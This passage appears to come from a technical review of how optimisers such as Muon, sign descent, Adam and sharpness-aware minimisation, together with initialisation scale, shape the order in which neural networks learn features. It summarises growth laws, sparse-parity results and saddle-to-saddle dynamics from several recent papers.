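If Muon simply learned everything at once, its success on large models would be surprising. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, point out that the equal speeds depend on exact gradients. Suppose the true gradient in one direction pushes the weight up with strength a, and a minibatch adds a Gaussian error ξ with standard deviation s. Muon uses the sign of the sum. Errors larger than a are as likely to flip the sign as to leave it alone, so they cancel on average, and only the errors smaller than a contribute:

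E[sign(a + ξ)] = P(|ξ| < a) = erf(a / (√2·s))

The error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows and is almost a straight line near zero. If a is three times s, the average step is 0.997 of a full step, much as with exact gradients. It falls to 0.16 of a full step if a is a fifth of s, and to 0.08 if a is a tenth of s. A weak gradient therefore produces an average step of about 0.8·a/s, which is proportional to the gradient again. Glasgow's proof for ReLU networks smooths the jump in the ReLU's slope in the same way, with the irrelevant inputs as the noise.

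This gives two growth laws for the strength w = p² of a direction in a balanced two-layer network, up to a rescaling of time:

large batch: dw/dt = √w · sign(σ − w)

small batch: dw/dt = √w · (σ − w)

The corresponding law for gradient flow is dw/dt = w(σ − w). For the small-batch law, Jacobs and Burkholz assume that the noise's standard deviation is proportional to the square root of the loss. No single direction's gradient can exceed √2 times the square root of the loss, so if the constant of proportionality is large enough, the noise outweighs every gradient throughout training. The Gaussian shape doesn't matter much, since a symmetric distribution with infinite variance gives the same proportional law. This is because Muon's step has a fixed size however extreme the gradient.

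For a network with L layers, the small-batch law becomes dw/dt = w^(1−1/L)(σ − w). The solutions, all starting from w = 10⁻⁶, show how much of the old separation returns. The first two columns of numbers give the time a direction takes to reach half its strength, as a multiple of the time for σ = 1. The last column gives the size of a spurious coefficient with a target of 0.1 when a true coefficient with a target of 1 reaches 0.9:

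| Training rule | σ = 2 | σ = 0.5 | Spurious coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow, 2 layers | 0.53 | 1.90 | 0.000005 |
| Large-batch Muon, 2 layers | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.1 |
| Small-batch Muon, 2 layers | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.03 |
| Small-batch Muon, 20 layers | 0.54 | 1.86 | 0.00001 |

With two layers, small batches restore the order but not the long waits. The weights still grow additively, now at a speed proportional to σ, because p = √w follows dp/dt = ½(σ − p²). Reducing the starting strength from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² therefore doesn't help small-batch Muon, where the spurious coefficient stays at 0.03, while under gradient flow it drops to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. With 20 layers, the growth law is almost the same as the one for gradient flow. In their simulations of two-layer networks, Jacobs and Burkholz saw clearer delays than the law implies. They suspect this is because real minibatch noise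 is concentrated in a few directions, while their model spreads it over all of them.

The laws also describe only the average step. Because Muon normalises the noise along with the gradient, the random part of a step does not shrink as the weights approach zero. A signal-free weight therefore takes a random walk, as it does in a network whose output weight is fixed at 1. Jacobs and Burkholz remove this random walk by taking the learning rate to zero, but it may matter at the learning rates people use.

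The end point of training also changes. For a diagonal network with L layers and a balanced initialisation that tends to zero, they prove that the averaged small-batch rule reaches the perfect fit with the smallest sum of |w|^(1+1/L). With two layers the exponent is 3/2, between 1, which favours sparse solutions, and 2, which spreads weight evenly. For the single equation 2w₁ + w₂ = 2, gradient flow from a tiny start ends at (1, 0), while small-batch sign descent with two layers ends at (0.89, 0.22). With 20 layers the exponent is 1.05 and w₂ is about 10⁻⁶.

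Jacobs and Burkholz tested this in a 20-layer diagonal network with five nonzero coefficients. Full-batch sign descent reached a low training loss but a dense, wrong solution. Small batches recovered the five coefficients, and so did full-batch training with injected Gaussian or heavy-tailed noise. Because injected noise alone was enough, the experiment directly tests whether noise causes the recovery.

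Their experiments on larger models measure only the effective rank at the end of training. In DeiT-small, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet photographs, smaller batches gave lower effective ranks at every learning rate they tried. The product of the query and key weights determines where each head attends, and its effective rank rose by roughly 42% from the smallest batch to the largest. For a language model with 162 million parameters trained on 3.2 billion tokens, quadrupling the batch raised the total effective rank from 42,928 to 43,182, or 0.6%. When they raised the learning rate along with the batch size, the increase was 0.3%. The reported uncertainties are below 20, so the trend is real but very small. With the number of tokens fixed, larger batches also mean fewer updates, which could itself affect the rank.

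Dragutinović and colleagues found that Muon lost the order in the pixel and routing tasks even though they used minibatches. On this account, minibatches preserve the order only if their noise is large compared with the gradients of the directions in question, and nobody has measured that ratio in those tasks.

### Adam and sign descent

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, the numerator and denominator have the same magnitude, so every weight moves up or down by the learning rate. With both averages switched off, Adam becomes sign descent, which moves every weight by that amount at every step. On a diagonal network, sign descent is the same as Muon without momentum, so the growth laws above also apply to it. A weight with a tiny but consistent gradient moves as fast as one with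 a large gradient, unless noise keeps flipping the gradient's sign.

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent with Adam on a classification task with one strong feature and one weak one. Examples with label −1 form one cluster on the left of the x₁ axis, and those with label +1 form two on the right, one above the axis and one below. A straight line based on x₁ alone separates the classes fairly well. The coordinate x₂ is uncorrelated with the label, but using it as well gives a better, bent boundary.

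For a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights, every neuron provably turns to the x₁ axis under gradient flow, so the decision boundary is a straight line. Under sign descent from a small initialisation, a neuron with a positive output weight that starts slightly above the axis has a small positive gradient in x₂, and taking the sign makes it as large as the gradient in x₁. The neuron therefore grows along (1, 1), and one that starts below the axis grows along (1, −1). For neurons with a negative output weight, the sign of the x₂ gradient flips at every step, so the x₂ updates cancel. The resulting boundary is bent, and under some conditions on the clusters it has a strictly lower test error than the straight one.

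The theorems use the average gradient over the whole distribution and only two inputs, both informative, so they don't show what sign descent does with hundreds of irrelevant inputs. Vasudeva and colleagues also found that Adam outperformed SGD on six benchmark datasets with spurious correlations. These results are consistent with the account but don't test it, because the benchmarks measure test accuracy. The pixel experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues shows that the comparison can reverse when the spurious feature is weak.

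### Sparse parities with a threshold

Modified sign descent can suppress irrelevant weights. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, studied a target that is the product of k out of d inputs, each equal to +1 or −1. Each neuron in their network raises its weighted sum to the power k, and the output weights are fixed at random signs. All incoming weights start at +1 or −1, so the initialisation is not small. They modified sign descent to ignore any gradient below a threshold and added weight decay, which multiplies every weight by 1 − η at each step (their decay strength is 1).

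An irrelevant weight has zero average gradient, so with a large enough batch its sample gradient stays under the threshold, and decay alone acts on it. In half of the neurons, the output sign matches the product of the signs of the k relevant weights. For a relevant weight of +1 in such a neuron, one step gives

(1 − η)·1 + η·1 = 1

so it keeps its size exactly. In the other half of the neurons, the gradient pushes the relevant weights towards zero, and they decay even faster than the irrelevant ones. After (k + 1)·ln(d)/η steps, every weight that should vanish is below d^(−(k+1)). With k = 3, d = 100 and η = 0.1, that is 184 steps to bring the irrelevant weights from 1 down to less than 10⁻⁸.

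To learn a parity of k inputs, the method needs about d^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors, as online SGD does. The proof tracks the relevant and irrelevant weights separately and shows that they separate, but the mechanism differs from that of small initialisation. The relevant weights stay at their initial values while the irrelevant ones shrink. Without the threshold and the decay, sampling error would move the irrelevant weights in full-sized steps.

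### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) modifies gradient descent to favour flat regions of the loss. At each step it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, show that this can reverse the order of learning in a two-layer diagonal network.

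Their simplest case is a single example with a weak feature of size 1 and a strong one of size 2, classified with the logistic loss. Suppose both layers have the same weight wⱼ for feature μⱼ. Apart from a factor common to all weights, SAM gives

dwⱼ/dt = μⱼ(1 − ρμⱼ/n) wⱼ,  where n = √(2 Σ μⱼ²wⱼ²)

The number n is the size of the gradient, without the common factor. Plain gradient descent is the case ρ = 0, where the strong feature always grows twice as fast as the weak one. With ρ = 1, the growth rates are 1 − 1/n for the weak feature and 2 − 4/n for the strong one. At n = 4 the strong feature grows faster (1 against 0.75), and at n = 2.5 the weak feature does (0.6 against 0.4). At n = 1.5 the weak feature grows while the strong one shrinks, and below n = 1 both shrink. As the weights grow, n rises, and the strong feature eventually overtakes the weak one. Smaller initial weights either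 spend longer in the range where the weak feature grows faster or collapse towards zero.

A second version of SAM perturbs every weight by the same amount ρ, up or down. In the two-layer case, weights that start above ρ then grow exponentially and those that start below it go to zero, whichever feature they belong to. A weak feature can therefore permanently dominate stronger ones if only its weight starts above ρ. A large ρ also works against a very small initialisation, because more weights then start below the threshold. Moon and colleagues derive these results for one example and find similar behaviour in simulations with several. Their calculation follows the growth of each direction, so it bears directly on the mechanism.

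### Neurons, kernels and attention heads

Transformers, like linear networks, can learn in stages. Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues found in *Transformers Learn Through Gradual Rank Increase* (2023) that the difference between a transformer's trained and initial weights increases in rank step by step. Their proof required small initial weights and diagonal weight matrices, but their experiments suggested that the pattern can occur without those restrictions.

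Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, give an explanation that covers several architectures. They treat a layer as a sum over units, where a unit is a neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that slides across an image) or an attention head. If a unit with zero weights outputs zero, a wider network can copy the best solution of a one-unit network by setting the extra units' weights to zero, and the gradient there is still zero. The best solution of a small network is therefore a stationary point, usually a saddle, of every wider network. The weights that make a wide network act like a narrow one also form a surface that gradient flow never leaves. If training escapes from a saddle along a path close to such a surface, it moves on to the saddle of a network with one more unit. Linear networks then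 gain rank, ReLU networks kinks, convolutional networks kernels and attention models heads.

Zhang and colleagues identify two reasons the escape might stay close to such a surface. In a linear network, the data separates the directions, because those with larger singular values grow faster. This works poorly when the values are close. If both start at 0.001, a direction with nine-tenths of the largest singular value reaches about 0.5 by the time the strongest reaches 1.

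In quadratic networks and linear attention, the random start separates the units. A unit's output weights and its incoming weights, which enter quadratically, speed up each other's growth, so the unit grows faster than exponentially, as did the overlaps that Ren and colleagues studied. A unit that starts even slightly smaller than the largest one is still near zero when the largest has grown. Quadratic networks therefore end up with a few large units and many near zero, while linear networks end up with low-rank weights spread over all units.

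Zhang and colleagues tested two predictions that follow from this distinction. Adding units should shorten the plateaus in linear attention, because the starting values of the leading units get closer together, but it should hardly affect a linear network. Making the singular values equal should remove the later plateaus in a linear network but not in linear attention. Simulations of two-layer models agreed with both predictions. Each simulation varied one cause and held the other fixed, so together they test the mechanism, though in models far smaller than those used in practice.

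A tanh network develops rank-one weights near zero, but it does not behave like a one-neuron network once the weights grow, so it may not approach the next saddle. Large random initial weights are far from every narrow-network surface, so the network does not learn in stages. A linear network whose large initial weights have low rank still learns in stages. The saddles and surfaces also exist in deep networks, but the analysis of the dynamics covers only two layers. It is still unknown which layer of a deep transformer gains the next unit.

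### Starting scale and layer growth in transformers

Zhongwang Zhang, Lin and colleagues reported in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions by Reasoning or Memorizing* (2024) that small starting weights led transformers to learn the component operations of a task and combine them, while large ones led them to memorise whole mappings. This difference resembles the one between rich and lazy training, but that does not establish that the same growth of weight directions produced it.

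*Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about growth. It reports that repeating a small dataset can train a network with less computation than using a large one. A two-layer network trained with full-batch gradient descent to compute the parity of 6 of its 20 inputs converged in 1,500 steps on 2¹⁴ examples, but took more than 2,000 on all 2²⁰ possible inputs. Each step on the full set also processes 64 times as many examples, so the smaller dataset reduced computation around a hundredfold.

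Their explanation again relies on the product of two layers. Take the neuron f(x) = ½a(w·x)² − 1 on the target x₁x₂, with w kept at length 1 and a tiny output weight a. The direction w turns slowly while a is small. The gradient of a is wᵀM̂w, where M̂ is the sample average of y x xᵀ. For a random w, this is about 1/d on the whole distribution, but about 1/√N on a sample of N examples, because chance correlations do not cancel. With d = 1,000 and N = 10,000, the output weight first grows about ten times as fast on the sample. The chance correlations that could later cause memorisation therefore speed up the search for the signal by increasing a, which makes w turn faster.

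If this is right, the labels in the first phase should not matter. Liu and colleagues trained first on a small set with random labels, then switched to the full data with true ones, and saw a speedup similar to that from true labels. On the parity task, they also found that the full dataset did as well as the small one when they shrank the first layer's initial weights and enlarged the others, or when they gave the first layer a higher learning rate. These experiments changed the relative growth of the layers and measured the effect on learning speed, so they bear directly on the mechanism. The theory fits the experiments less well, because the proof predicts a clear advantage for small datasets when the width is much larger than d², but the gap was widest in narrow networks.

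In small transformers trained with AdamW, most of the gap came from the query and key weights. With fresh examples in every batch, the best starting scale for these weights on the parity task was eight times the default, which makes the attention scores 64 times as large. With a small dataset repeated for 100 passes, the best scale was only twice the default. When the training set grew in six phases, the default was already best. Normalising queries and keys to a fixed length, a common practice in large models, had a similar effect on the parity task with fresh data and removed the initial plateau, but slowed learning on modular addition and on a task that required linear regression within the input sequence.
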